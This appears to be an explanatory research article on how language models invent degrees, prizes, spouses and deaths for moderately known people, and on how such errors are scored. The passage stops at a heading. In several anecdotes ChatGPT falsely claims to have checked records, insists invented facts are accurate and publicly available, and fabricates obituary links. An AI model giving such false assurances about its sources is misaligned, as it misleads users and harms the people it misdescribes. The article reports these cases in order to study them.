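# Invented details about moderately known people in AI-written biographies, obituaries and citations

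## What the errors are and how they can be counted

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a short biography of almost anyone with a public record, but they often get the outline right and a detail wrong. PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, once credited the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker with the International League's Pitcher of the Year award. According to Wikipedia, he won Pitcher of the Week. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found the error while checking machine-written biographies of 183 people for *FActScore*. Hacker did play in the league and win an award, so a reader who had never heard of him would have little reason to doubt the rest.

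Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it more widely, for output that conflicts with the facts or with the user's instructions, but in a biography the conflict with the facts matters most. The people at issue are known but not famous, such as a character actor, a mid-career professor or a former minister in a small country. Models have invented degrees, prizes, children, publications and deaths for such people.

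### How a model comes to write about a person

A language model writes by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write a biography, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. This process does not include checking a record of the person's life unless someone has attached a search engine, and Hacker's award shows that a search engine does not remove the problem.

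The probabilities come from training, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the expected adjustment from a fact as proportional to that fact's share of the training text. A fact that appears thousands of times moves the numbers steadily in one direction, while one that appears twice produces two small adjustments, which later text on other matters can overwrite. A model may thus have learned firmly that someone is a hydrologist, because nearly every page about her mentions it, but almost nothing about the year of her doctorate. If it starts a sentence about the doctorate anyway, it is likely to fill in a typical year. The alternative is abstention, meaning a refusal to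 answer or a reply such as "I don't know."

Most people are in the hydrologist's position or a worse one. The long tail is the many people and facts that each appear rarely in the training text. Badhe and colleagues note that researchers share no definition of it, but counts give a fair idea of its size. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens that mentions 7.3 million entities (people, places, organisations and other named things). About 13,000 of them have more than 1,000 hyperlinked mentions each. Some 3.2 million have between one and ten.

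### Measuring how well known someone is

Entity frequency is how often a person or thing appears in a model's training text. Researchers can count it when that text is publicly available. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses software that links each name in the text to the Wikipedia entry it refers to. An entity's frequency is the total number of linked mentions under all forms of its name, while mentions under one exact form are counted separately and give a smaller number. Linking is difficult when people have common names. Human checkers can also confuse such people. Two checkers working for Min and colleagues disagreed about a fact because Carlos J. Alfonso and Carlos Alfonso are different men.

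Even a good count of how often a person is named can fail to show how often a particular fact about them is stated, since someone with thousands of mentions may have a birthplace that only one page gives. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts facts instead, by looking for single sentences that probably express a given fact.

Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers usually estimate how often a person appears in it from the page views of the person's Wikipedia article, the number of mentions or links inside Wikipedia, or, for a scholar, the number of citations. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of facts that point to an entity in a graph of 432,562 checked facts. This number rises with both page views and the frequency of the name in Wikipedia.

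*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares people's page views with how often they are mentioned in the training text of the OLMo models, whose makers have released all 7.4 trillion tokens of it. The sample consists of the 200 people with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. The rank correlation between mentions and page views, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.82 for the whole sample, largely because page views separate the two groups well. It is 0.56 among the 200 most mentioned people and practically zero among the 200 least mentioned. Moderately known people fall between the two groups, so the study doesn't test how well page views rank them.

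Someone who became known last month has many page views but is almost absent from the training text of a model trained last year, so Mozafari and colleagues counted page views only up to the date where the training text ends. Min and colleagues used whichever was larger, page views or mentions in Wikipedia, because software sometimes fails to link a mention to a person and a page title sometimes doesn't match a name. They then sorted people into five bands, from under 100 to over 100,000.

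A moderately known person is someone who appears in the training text, but too little for a model to learn most details of their life reliably. This works as a description, but using it to test whether errors are more common for such people would be circular, because it defines them by the model's unreliability. A test needs a measure of fame that doesn't depend on the model's mistakes. Qiu and colleagues offer a usable one based on Wikipedia page views, which anyone can look up. They average a subject's monthly views over three years and class subjects below 1,000 as the long tail and those above 100,000 as popular. Middling fame lies between these thresholds, at roughly 33 to 3,300 views a day. This band is very wide, since its best-known members get a hundred times the views of its least known. The thresholds were also set to choose 90 subjects of all kinds from Chinese Wikipedia, so they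 may not suit people in particular, or the heavier traffic of the English edition.

### Scoring a text fact by fact

A biography is rarely true or false as a whole, and often a single sentence is neither. Min and colleagues therefore split the text into atomic facts, short single claims that a checker can take one at a time. Here is an invented biography of an invented person:

> Agnes Morbeck is a Danish hydrologist. She grew up in Aarhus and has two children. She took her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen in 1990. She heads a river laboratory and won the Danish Hydrology Medal.

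Suppose that she really finished the doctorate in 1993 and never won the medal. The four sentences yield eight atomic facts:

| Atomic fact | Slot | Correct? | Valence of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is Danish | nationality | yes | |
| She is a hydrologist | profession | yes | |
| She grew up in Aarhus | origin | yes | |
| She has two children | family | yes | |
| Her doctorate is from Copenhagen | degree: place | yes | |
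| Her doctorate dates from 1990 | degree: year | no | neither better nor worse |
| She heads a river laboratory | post | yes | |
| She won the Danish Hydrology Medal | prize | no | better |

The second column relies on three terms. A genre template is the set of items that texts of one kind usually contain. For a biography, these include a degree, a post, a prize and a family. Each item is a slot, and the genre default is the most typical value for a slot across texts of that genre, whoever the subject is. Valence, in the last column, is whether a false detail makes its subject look better, worse or neither.

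The score itself uses none of this. For a text $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a source of knowledge $C$, such as Wikipedia, Min and colleagues define

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

which is simply the share of facts that the source supports. Morbeck's biography gets 6/8, or 75 percent. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over all the requests to which it responds.

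If a second model writes a longer biography of Morbeck with 20 atomic facts, 3 of them false, it scores 85 percent. The longer text is better than the first by the share of false facts (15 percent against 25) but worse by their number (three against two). A reader who wants to know how far to trust any one statement needs the share, while Morbeck, who has to get the errors corrected, will care more about the number.

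Real models also show this reversal. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) reprints the scores that Min and colleagues' automatic checker gave to two OpenAI models, 73.1 percent for GPT-4 and 71.6 percent for ChatGPT. But GPT-4 wrote about 61 atomic facts per biography, and ChatGPT wrote 37. These figures imply very roughly 16 unsupported facts per biography for GPT-4 and 11 for ChatGPT, so GPT-4 left more to correct despite its slightly better score.

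In Lage and Ostermann's comparison, the same GPT-4 biographies score 73.1, 59.9 or 50.1 percent depending on which programs do the splitting and checking. Across ten models, the scores from the different checkers correlate almost perfectly (above 0.99), so comparing models within one study is fairly safe, but percentages from studies with different checkers should not be compared.

The method also makes three assumptions that do not always hold for biographies. The first is that every atomic fact has equal weight. A wrong year then lowers the score as much as a false report of a death, and filler counts as much as substance. Min and colleagues split one sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia's television work into eight facts, one of which was that *ASAP* is a TV show. This is true and raises the score, though it is hardly a fact about Garcia. The second assumption is that the source is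 consistent, but Wikipedia gave two different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See. The third is that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute. This mostly held, since two human checkers who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88 to 96 percent of facts, depending on which model wrote them.

A more serious problem here is that an "unsupported" claim may still be true. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, reused Min and colleagues' labels for ChatGPT's biographies and changed every label other than "supported" to "False". One example they print is a life of the soap-opera actor Doug Sheehan, split into eleven facts. The only one marked false is that he was born in Santa Monica, California. He was in fact born there, and TheWrap's *Doug Sheehan, ‘Knots Landing’ and ‘General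 Hospital’ Actor, Dies at 75* gives the same birthplace. Min and colleagues had tried to measure this kind of mistake. They searched the whole web for 30 unsupported facts about rare and very rare people and found that 3 were true. With such a small sample, the true proportion could easily be half that or double. The direction of the bias is clearer than its size. A checker that relies on Wikipedia will probably overstate errors about less-known people more than errors about the famous, because less-known people tend to have thinner Wikipedia pages.

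Finally, the score measures only what a text contains. A model that writes just "Agnes Morbeck is a Danish hydrologist" gets 100 percent if that is true, and abstentions are left out of the average. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts next to the score. Abstention can also earn partial credit, as in Qiu and colleagues' test, where models look for planted errors instead of writing and get half a point for answering "uncertain".

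### Three claims and what would count against them

One claim about these inventions is that they are most common for people of middling fame. The proposed reason is that a model has enough information about famous people to be right and so little about unknown people that it abstains, while for those in between it has enough to start a biography but too little to finish it accurately. An error rate that kept rising as people became more obscure would count against this claim. But the result can depend on whether errors are counted per text written or per request. Suppose a model writes ten-fact biographies of 100 moderately known people, with three false facts in each. Asked about 100 obscure people, it declines 80 times and writes 20 ten-fact biographies with six false facts in each. The share of false facts in the texts it writes is higher for the obscure people (60 percent against 30),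 but the average number of false facts per request is lower (1.2 against 3). The same behaviour therefore contradicts the claim when errors are counted per text and supports it when they are counted per request, so a study of fame and error means little unless readers know how it treated abstention.

Some also claim that the invented details follow the conventions of the genre. This is partly true by definition, since a biography consists mostly of standard biographical details and nearly any error in it will be in one of them. To be worth testing, the claim has to predict that the false details change with the genre even when the person stays the same, with a prize appearing in the biography, a surviving spouse in the obituary and a co-authored paper in the reference list. It should also predict that the false values cluster around those typical of the genre, rather than scattering as widely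 as other wrong guesses.

Another claim, flattery, is that false details tend to make their subjects look better. It fails if damaging inventions are as common as flattering ones, or if nearly all inventions are neutral, like Morbeck's misdated doctorate. Testing it also requires a baseline. People mostly write biographies of those who have achieved something, so a model that fills gaps with typical details will invent prizes, and flatter its subjects, without any separate tendency to flatter. Genres that usually contain unfavourable details can distinguish the two explanations. If a model invents offences in a crime report as readily as it invents medals in a biography, the flattery in biographies comes from the genre rather than from a separate tendency to flatter.

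## Biographies: added degrees, prizes and families

Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar who has taught at Harvard and MIT, holds only a bachelor's degree. In 2023, he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for his biography. He reported in a column for the British magazine Prospect that it kept giving him a master's degree, usually from Harvard, or sometimes a doctorate from MIT.

Zuckerman then asked friends, some of them notable academics, to try the same thing. The biographies gave some of them awards they had never won, such as a MacArthur fellowship, the American "genius grant." Several computer scientists were given Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel prize in computer science. Nearly every biography included a spouse and two children, even when the friend was single, and a few ended with the friend's early death.

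Zuckerman attributes the invented details to ChatGPT imitating published biographies. These are mostly about people with prestigious degrees and several awards, and those who mention their families tend to be happy with them. Professional biographies rarely mention that someone lives alone. If he is right, ChatGPT adds a spouse and two children by default, as readily for a single person as for a married one.

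The explanation also implies that whether an error flatters or diminishes a person depends on how they compare with the typical subject of a biography. A scholar without a doctorate gains one, but an error about the doctorate adds little for a scholar who already has one, and someone with an unusually long list of honours ought to lose a few. Zuckerman reports no losses, but people overlook a missing prize more easily than a false one.

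### Other reports from ChatGPT's first months

Staff at the technology news site Futurism got similar results, Harrison Dupré reports in *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They're Littered With Fabrications*. ChatGPT correctly described the managing editor, Jon Christian, as a journalist who covers technology and science, but invented several prestigious awards and a teaching post at Columbia. For Harrison Dupré, it invented a physics and computer science education at MIT, several influential books and a place on Forbes' "30 under 30" list. The economist Gary Smith told her that ChatGPT got only his professorship at Pomona College right. Its false claims about him included consulting for the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund and a 2010 award from Claremont Graduate University.

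Some errors in these reports make a person sound more accomplished, while others are just wrong. ChatGPT said that Scott Nover, who hosted a podcast for the news site Quartz, worked at Axios, had graduated from American University and had won a National Press Club award. Only the award made him sound more accomplished. The other two errors replaced Quartz with another news site and George Washington University, where he had studied, with another university in Washington. His colleague Michelle Cheng was described as a former employee of Quartz, where she still worked. The blog post *AI hallucinations* (2023) reports that ChatGPT falsely credited the blogger with a $100,000 poetry prize and also upgraded his wife, a composer and string player, to a world-famous pianist.

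People mostly publish such results when they are funny or alarming, not when the biography is right or gets only a graduation year wrong, so the reports probably overstate how common false prizes were. Most also come from journalists and academics, whose professional biographies tend to mention awards. Zuckerman doesn't say how many friends he asked, or how many of them really had a spouse and two children. Russell, a computer scientist, tried five chatbot biographies, mostly of people he knew well, and found errors in all five. Google's chatbot Bard would write a 500-word biography only of very well-known people, but it still got several details wrong about the technology journalist Kara Swisher.

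Asking ChatGPT about its errors did not help explain them. It described a recently divorced friend of Zuckerman's as married with two children. When Zuckerman questioned the biography, ChatGPT replied that it had checked its records and that she had announced the divorce on her blog in 2019. When the writer Bill Murray Jr. asked for the sources of his false biography, ChatGPT told him that the information was accurate and publicly available. It produced both replies by predicting plausible text, as it had the biographies.

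### Tracing one false biography

In *ChatGPT lies about me*, Josh Bernoff, who writes business books, printed the chatbot's 142-word answer to "Who is Josh Bernoff?" and counted 11 false statements. A day later, in *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, he tried to find out where the errors came from and counted 14 in the same answer. In the longer list, he counted the false Harvard MBA as two errors, one for the degree and one for the school, and included "well-known," which he says he isn't, though that is a matter of judgement. Even when the checker is the subject and knows every fact, an error count depends on how finely he divides the text and how strictly he reads it.

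Bernoff searched the web for the phrases that looked suspicious. ChatGPT had called him a "well-known author, speaker, and strategic advisor," and he found 105 million pages containing those four terms. He concluded that ChatGPT had identified him as an author and then added words that usually accompany authors. This is a reasonable guess, but the count shows only that the words are common, and a search for nearly any business phrase would also find many pages. He also found biographies from talks he had given around 2010, when he worked at the research company Forrester, that described him as an expert on marketing or business strategy. That part of ChatGPT's answer may have been out of date rather than invented.

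Several other errors exaggerate something true. ChatGPT listed Bernoff as a contributor to the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, which had only quoted him. It credited him with several bestsellers, though he had one, and called him a recognised expert on customer experience, though he had only edited a book about it. It also listed expertise in "digital transformation", which he had never written about but which often appears alongside customer experience in business writing.

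The degrees are harder to explain. ChatGPT gave Bernoff an MBA from Harvard Business School and a bachelor's degree in classics from Harvard College. He actually has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Penn State and began a doctorate at MIT. His frequent articles in the *Harvard Business Review* may have linked his name with the business school. ChatGPT may also have confused him with Charlene Li, his co-author on the bestseller *Groundswell*, who has an MBA and an undergraduate degree from Harvard. Or it may have given him the kind of degree it associates with business authors in general. One biography can't show which explanation is right, but someone could test the last one by requesting biographies of many business authors with no connection to Harvard and counting how many received Harvard degrees.

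Zuckerman's false degrees are ambiguous in the same way, because he had taught at the two universities that supposedly awarded them. The AI may have added advanced degrees because they are typical of the genre, and taken the universities' names from his career.

ChatGPT also replaced real achievements with false ones, as Lin (2023) found in *Errors From ChatGPT*. Herb Lin, who studies cybersecurity policy at Stanford, had testified before Congress four times since 2015. ChatGPT mentioned none of this testimony and said he had testified to two committees he had never appeared before. This didn't make him look more distinguished than he was, because he had real testimony it could have listed. ChatGPT also said he had taught at the University of California, Berkeley, where he had only lectured, and at Johns Hopkins, where he had neither taught nor lectured. The errors were so plausible that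 Lin briefly wondered whether he had testified to the two committees.

### One researcher and 33 models

The anecdotes mostly leave out dull errors and answers with no errors at all. Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, recorded both. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he sent dozens of models the same request, "biography of Martin Monperrus," between April 2025 and February 2026, using their programming interfaces rather than the chat websites. Where a model allowed it, he set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. He read every answer himself and counted the incorrect facts.

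Unlike a checker who relies on Wikipedia, Monperrus knows where he has worked and what he has won, and he has no known namesakes with whom he could be confused. He describes himself as not widely known and presents the test as representative of questions about average people, but he is a better example of a moderately known person. His own *Short biography of Martin Monperrus* lists a funded chair, a 2024 award for an influential paper and election as a fellow of the engineering association IEEE, which is a longer public record than most average people have.

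Monperrus's full table lists 33 models. Thirteen of them made no errors, and the median is two. At the other end are Moonshot's Kimi K2 with eight errors, xAI's Grok 4 with nine and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with ten or more. Monperrus also prints many of the false details, which fall into slots as follows:

| Slot | True value | False values |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 1981 | 1978 |
| Hobby | not photography | photography |
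| Doctorate: year | 2008 | 2007, 2009 |
| Doctorate: school | Rennes | Lille, Bordeaux |
| Doctorate: topic | model-driven software engineering | aspect-oriented programming, genetic algorithms, debugging, program analysis |
| Doctorate: supervisor | Jean-Marc Jézéquel | Mireille Ducassé |
| Master's degree | Compiègne | Lille, École Centrale de Lille, Rennes |
| Postdoctoral post | Darmstadt | McGill, Inria, Lille, Rennes, Gothenburg |
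| University post | KTH, earlier Lille | Bordeaux, Paris-Saclay, EPFL |
| Research group | none of these | five invented names |
| Software tools | Astor, among others | GenProg, AstOrGen, PAR, Genet, RepairThemAll, Javalanche, Spector |
| Awards | IEEE Fellow, ACM SIGSOFT Impact Paper Award | ACM Distinguished Scientist, European Research Council (ERC) grant, best-paper awards |

Most of these 37 distinct false values do nothing for his standing. A doctorate from Bordeaux is no better than one from Rennes, and finishing it in 2007 instead of 2008 makes no difference. McGill or EPFL may sound grander than Darmstadt to some readers, but all three are respectable institutions. Only the three awards and perhaps the seven tools make him look more accomplished, and the other 27 values are roughly neutral.

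The false awards came from three models, Grok 3, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-20b. Neither gpt-3.5-turbo nor gpt-4 invented any, although models with those names ran ChatGPT in 2023, when Zuckerman and the others were credited with false prizes. gpt-3.5-turbo made five other errors about Monperrus and gpt-4 made seven. Both dated the doctorate a year late, and gpt-4 also gave a wrong birth year. The lack of false awards from these two models suggests that the upgrade was less universal than the anecdotes imply. It also fits Zuckerman's explanation, since Monperrus already has the doctorate and professorship that an academic biography usually includes.

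The split between neutral and flattering errors covers only the examples Monperrus printed. His table implies at least 96 errors, counting repeats, and his examples include none of the 20 made by Kimi K2, OpenAI's o4-mini and the Allen Institute's Molmo 2. He may have picked the examples because they were easy to classify or interesting to read. The share of flattering errors in a full list could be larger or smaller.

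### Where the false values came from

Many of the wrong values are close to the truth. Every wrong year for Monperrus's doctorate is 2007 or 2009, one year off. Guesses based only on his being a professor could have ranged over several decades, so the models had probably learned roughly when he graduated. "AstOrGen" looks like a garbled version of Astor, a tool he did write.

Other errors attached a real institution from his career to the wrong degree or job. From 2011 to 2017 Monperrus worked at the University of Lille and was affiliated with the French computer science institute Inria. Models placed his doctorate, his master's degree and a postdoctoral post at Lille, and another postdoctoral post at Inria. They also placed his master's degree and his postdoctoral post at Rennes, where he took his doctorate. The table lists ten wrong institutions for his two degrees and the postdoctoral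 post, and he did study or work at six of them at another time. The models seem to have learned which institutions go with his name better than they learned what he did at each.

The remaining institutions, such as McGill and Gothenburg, do not appear in his short biography, and neither does GenProg, a well-known automatic software repair program that other researchers wrote. Monperrus also works on automatic repair, so the models may have supplied a famous example from his field. The ERC grant is perhaps the most likely genre default, because these grants are a common mark of success for professors in Europe and models from two companies said he had one.

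The invented research groups show most clearly that a model can learn what kind of detail belongs in a biography without learning the detail itself. Five models gave five different names for a software professor's research group, and none was correct. The names included the "Software Technology research group – SOFT" and the "AI for Software Engineering research group – AI4SE." All five contain the word "software" and end in an acronym. One model called the group "Software Reliability and Transformation" and gave its acronym as STAMP, which doesn't match the initials.

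### What the scores can bear

Monperrus calls the thirteen scores of zero promising, but some of them may come from short answers. The shortest answer, from OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, had no errors, while the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long and had the most. Monperrus counts false facts but not true ones, so the share of false facts, which FActScore would give, is unknown. One large Qwen model, which is not in his table, replied that there was no widely recognised figure named Martin Monperrus. He considers this reply correct but useless as a biography.

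Monperrus lists twelve models whose answers included the words "I don't have." Six of the twelve made no errors, so some of the thirteen models with perfect scores may have partly or wholly declined the request. But the other six include Grok 4, which made nine errors, so the phrase doesn't reliably show that a model declined. At least one model with a perfect score, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a full biography, with six sections ranging from Monperrus's academic background to his professional service.

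Newer models did not reliably make fewer errors. OpenAI's o3-mini made none and its successor o4-mini made seven. GPT-5 made none, GPT-5.1 two and GPT-5.2 none. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, but the later Gemini 3 Pro made four. Monperrus suggests that invented details are more common in smaller models but says this needs more research. His table gives mixed support, since the small GPT-4o mini made no errors and the larger GPT-4o made two. Each model gave only one answer, so such differences may depend on how much each happened to write. At zero temperature, repeating the request would probably produce much the same answer, but a slightly different request might have produced other errors. All the scores concern one man, so a model that did well on Monperrus could still do badly on another professor.

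The report also has two inconsistencies between its text and its table. The text mentions 29 models, but the table lists 33. Monperrus queried four of those in December 2025 or later, so 29 is probably the total from before he added them. The text reports eight errors for GPT-4, while the table lists seven. Neither discrepancy affects the overall findings much, though the second is another sign that a careful subject can count the errors in the same biography in two ways.

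Monperrus also tested whether models could check the biographies. He gave five models a list of the false facts he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. He scored them with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the model reported, and equals 1 for a perfect checker. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93 and GPT-4o mini 0.29. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had made four errors in its own biography of him and GPT-4o mini had made none, so spotting known errors is evidently a different skill from avoiding them. This method also requires someone to find the errors first, so it can't replace the biography's subject as a checker when a model invents something new.

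### Zuckerman's biography three years later

A newer model has also inflated Zuckerman's credentials. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) describes an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that three models wrote without searching the web. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote the encyclopedia's article *Ethan Zuckerman*. The page names the version as V3.2, though the main paper names an earlier one, V3-0324. According to the article, Zuckerman has a bachelor's and a master's degree from Harvard, won a MacArthur fellowship in 2006 and teaches at the University of Michigan.

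Google's *Ethan Zuckerman* panel lists Williams as his college and 1973 as his birth year, so he would have been about 18 when he finished the supposed 1991 Harvard degree. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ethan Zuckerman* page places him at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The DeepSeek article also credits him with *The Wealth of Networks*, which Yochai Benkler wrote, and gives his real book *Rewire* a false subtitle. It omits his later book *Mistrust* and Global Voices, the international blogging community he co-founded.

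The Harvard master's is the same false degree that ChatGPT usually gave Zuckerman in 2023, and the MacArthur is one of the prizes it gave his friends. Both models may have filled gaps in what they had learned with typical details. But DeepSeek's training text may also include Zuckerman's column, which mentions the Harvard master's and the MacArthur grant to say that they were false. A model that learned which words occur together, but not the denial, could repeat the error because he had written about it.

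The article does not mention a spouse or children. That would make sense if the model follows the conventions of the genre, since short encyclopedia entries on scholars often leave out the family. One article proves little, but Saeed and Razniewski's method may show how a template creates a gap for the model to fill. Their system has the model propose section headings suited to the subject, then write the article to match. Zuckerman's article ends with a section headed "Awards and recognition." Once a model has proposed such a heading, it is likely to write about awards whether or not it has learned of any.

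Saeed and Razniewski's own audit catches swapped values more easily than added ones. They compared claims by GPT-5 mini, another of the three models, with Wikipedia and other reference sites. In a random sample covering all kinds of subjects, these sources supported 68.4 percent of the claims, contradicted 1.2 percent, and could neither confirm nor refute the other 30.5 percent. An invented prize is especially likely to end up in this last group. A reference page that gives Zuckerman's birth year as 1973 contradicts any other year, but a page that doesn't mention a MacArthur fellowship usually doesn't deny one either. The low contradiction rate therefore doesn't show that such errors are rare, and added prizes and children are the errors that made the 2023 reports memorable. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a later paper on the same encyclopedia, acknowledges that an unconfirmed claim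 may be obscure knowledge or a plausible invention.

Other people have also checked what models write about them. In *When AI goes berserk, be prepared to die*, Engracia (2025) reports that DeepSeek described him as a labour leader who was shot dead in 2005. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares 366 generated scenes with its author's own life. The newest models in Monperrus's table date from around the end of 2025, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of the models released since. Monperrus hopes to extend his test to other researchers. Including some without a doctorate would be useful because it would show how many models invent one for them.

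## Obituaries: false deaths and invented survivors

In his Prospect column, Zuckerman suggests that some of his friends' biographies included early deaths because many biographies online are obituaries. Like a biography, an obituary sums up and praises a career, but it also reports a death and usually gives an age, a cause and a list of surviving relatives. If a model's account of a living person starts to resemble an obituary, a death becomes a likely continuation, and once the text contains a death, the other details become likely too.

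Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who specialises in privacy, describes how ChatGPT falsely reported his death in The Register's *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (2023). The first time he used ChatGPT, he began by asking who Alexander Hanff was. The first three paragraphs of the answer gave the wrong birthplace and birth year, but summarised his career correctly and rather flatteringly. In the last paragraph, ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 2019.

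When Hanff asked how he had died, ChatGPT replied that the public reports of his death did not include the cause. He asked what the media had reported, and it named several news outlets. He asked for a link to the Guardian's obituary, and it produced links to articles that had never existed. Hanff had written for the Guardian himself and thought its journalists would have contacted him or his family before reporting his death.

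Each of these questions was a request for another detail of the kind found in obituaries. Answering "How did he die?" meant accepting that he was dead and giving a cause, and real obituaries often say that "the cause was not disclosed". The next two questions were requests for the names of newspapers and a web address. Hanff concluded that ChatGPT was doubling down on a lie, but the conversation already included the claim that he was dead, and the later replies were consistent with it. The first answer is harder to explain, because he had asked only who he was.

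Several people who read about the case asked ChatGPT the same question and got very similar answers. Hanff reports that the false death disappeared from the answers after some of these readers told ChatGPT he was alive. A correction in one conversation does not normally change the answers other users get, so an update by OpenAI or chance may be the better explanation.

In *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead*, Tony Polanco describes a similar answer from early 2023. A colleague at the technology site Tom's Guide had asked ChatGPT about prominent games journalists, including Polanco. The answer correctly named a gaming site he had written for and the podcast he hosts, but said he had died in April 2021 and called him a beloved figure whose "passing was a great loss to the gaming industry." When his colleagues asked again, and then asked how he had died, ChatGPT changed the date to 13 September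 2021. It gave his age at death as 38, though he was 41 at the time, and again said the cause had never been disclosed.

ChatGPT gave two different dates of death for Polanco, which suggests that it had not learned any particular date. The facts about his podcast and employers, by contrast, stayed roughly right. The second date also falls in the month that ChatGPT gave as the end of its information.

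These false deaths also bear on the claim about flattery. The report of Polanco's death came with praise that he himself found exaggerated. A tendency to flatter would explain the praise but not the death, while imitation of obituaries explains both, since obituaries usually speak well of the dead.

Chatbots also fill in missing details when people ask for an obituary outright. In *How AI-generated ‘news’ creates trauma*, Gigacz asked ChatGPT for an obituary of himself, specifying that he had died suddenly on Wednesday, 25 July 2024. The weekday was a deliberate mistake, as the date fell on a Thursday. ChatGPT repeated it and added that he had died at 54, although the request mentioned no age.

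### Survivors added to lists of facts

Axelsson and Skantze (2023) came closer to an experiment in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, though they were mainly interested in how well a model turns a database into readable text. They took their facts from Wikidata, a public database run by the foundation behind Wikipedia. Each fact has three parts, as in "Georgina Cassar / Sport / rhythmic gymnastics." They drew 70 sets of seven connected facts, each set centered on a person, and made two altered copies of every set.

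The counterfactual copies replaced the people, places and dates with others of the same kind from Wikidata, so the facts no longer belonged together. The fictional copies used names that GPT-3, an older model, had made up. All three versions kept the same structure. If the original set gave a date of death and a child, both copies did too, so the model had the same opportunities to add something each time.

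Axelsson and Skantze gave gpt-3.5-turbo one fact to turn into a sentence, then asked it to insert the other six. In both prompts they told it not to insert "any other information or commentary," and in the second they also asked it to keep the text as short as possible. They read the 210 texts themselves, because paid online workers had agreed too little in pilot tests, and marked every text that contained something extra. For each version, they also checked whether each of the 490 supplied facts was present, missing or contradicted.

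| Version | Texts with additions (of 70) | Additions described in the appendix | "Survived by" | Supplied facts contradicted (of 490) | Supplied facts missing (of 490) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 12 | 12 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Fictional | 9 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 13 |

The counts of 12, 10 and 9 give a p-value of 0.798. If additions were equally common in all three versions, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 80 percent of the time. The appendix, which is supposed to list every addition, has only seven for the fictional version, which makes the total 29 rather than 31. With that count, the p-value falls to about 0.52, which still gives no sign of a difference.

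Axelsson and Skantze single out unfounded statements that the subject was "survived by" a relative as a recurring problem. The appendix contains four such statements, which invent a sibling for one real person, a wife for another, a son for a counterfactual person, and a father and spouse for a fictional one. Most of the other additions connect two supplied facts in a way the list did not support. For example, one list said that a man had worked at the technical university in Dresden and, separately, that he had died, but the generated text said he died while still working there.

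The model may have produced the lists of survivors in the same way. Given a man's date of death and his son's name, it would only have had to add that the son outlived him. The appendix doesn't reproduce the lists, so it is unclear how many of the relatives were invented. Still, the model used "survived by", an obituary phrase, when asked for a short sentence stating a few facts.

If additions really are as common for fictional people as for real ones, the model cannot be drawing most of them from what it has learned about the subject, because it has learned nothing about a person whose name GPT-3 made up for the test. It also cannot be drawing most of them from pages about other people with the same name, unless a made-up name happens to match a real one. The claim about middling fame would also need refining, because the model can invent a surviving spouse for someone absent from its training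 text once somebody supplies enough facts to start a text. People of middling fame would be at risk because the model can supply those first few facts itself.

But 31 cases are too few to establish that the rates are equal. Additions appeared in 17 percent of the factual texts and 13 percent of the fictional ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points fewer additions for real people to 16 points more. If the true rates were 26 percent for real people and 13 percent for fictional ones, a comparison of two groups of 70 would miss the difference about half the time. The four "survived by" phrases, split two, one and one, are too few to show whether a person being real affects how often survivors are added. They also can't be converted to a rate, because Axelsson and Skantze do not report how many of the lists mentioned a death.

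They also counted any information beyond the list as an addition, whether or not it was true. For example, the model may have learned that a real man's wife outlived him. So for real subjects, 12 is an upper limit on the number of texts with false additions.

Whether the subject was real did affect other errors. The model contradicted more of the supplied facts when they were true and omitted more when they were fictional, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Axelsson and Skantze take this as evidence that a model's prior knowledge affects how faithfully it reproduces the facts it is given. The even split in additions therefore does not prove that memory plays no part.

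The problem of added facts is older than chatbots. *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata* (2017) reports that a far smaller model that wrote single sentences from the same database also inserted facts the data did not support.

### Deaths borrowed from namesakes

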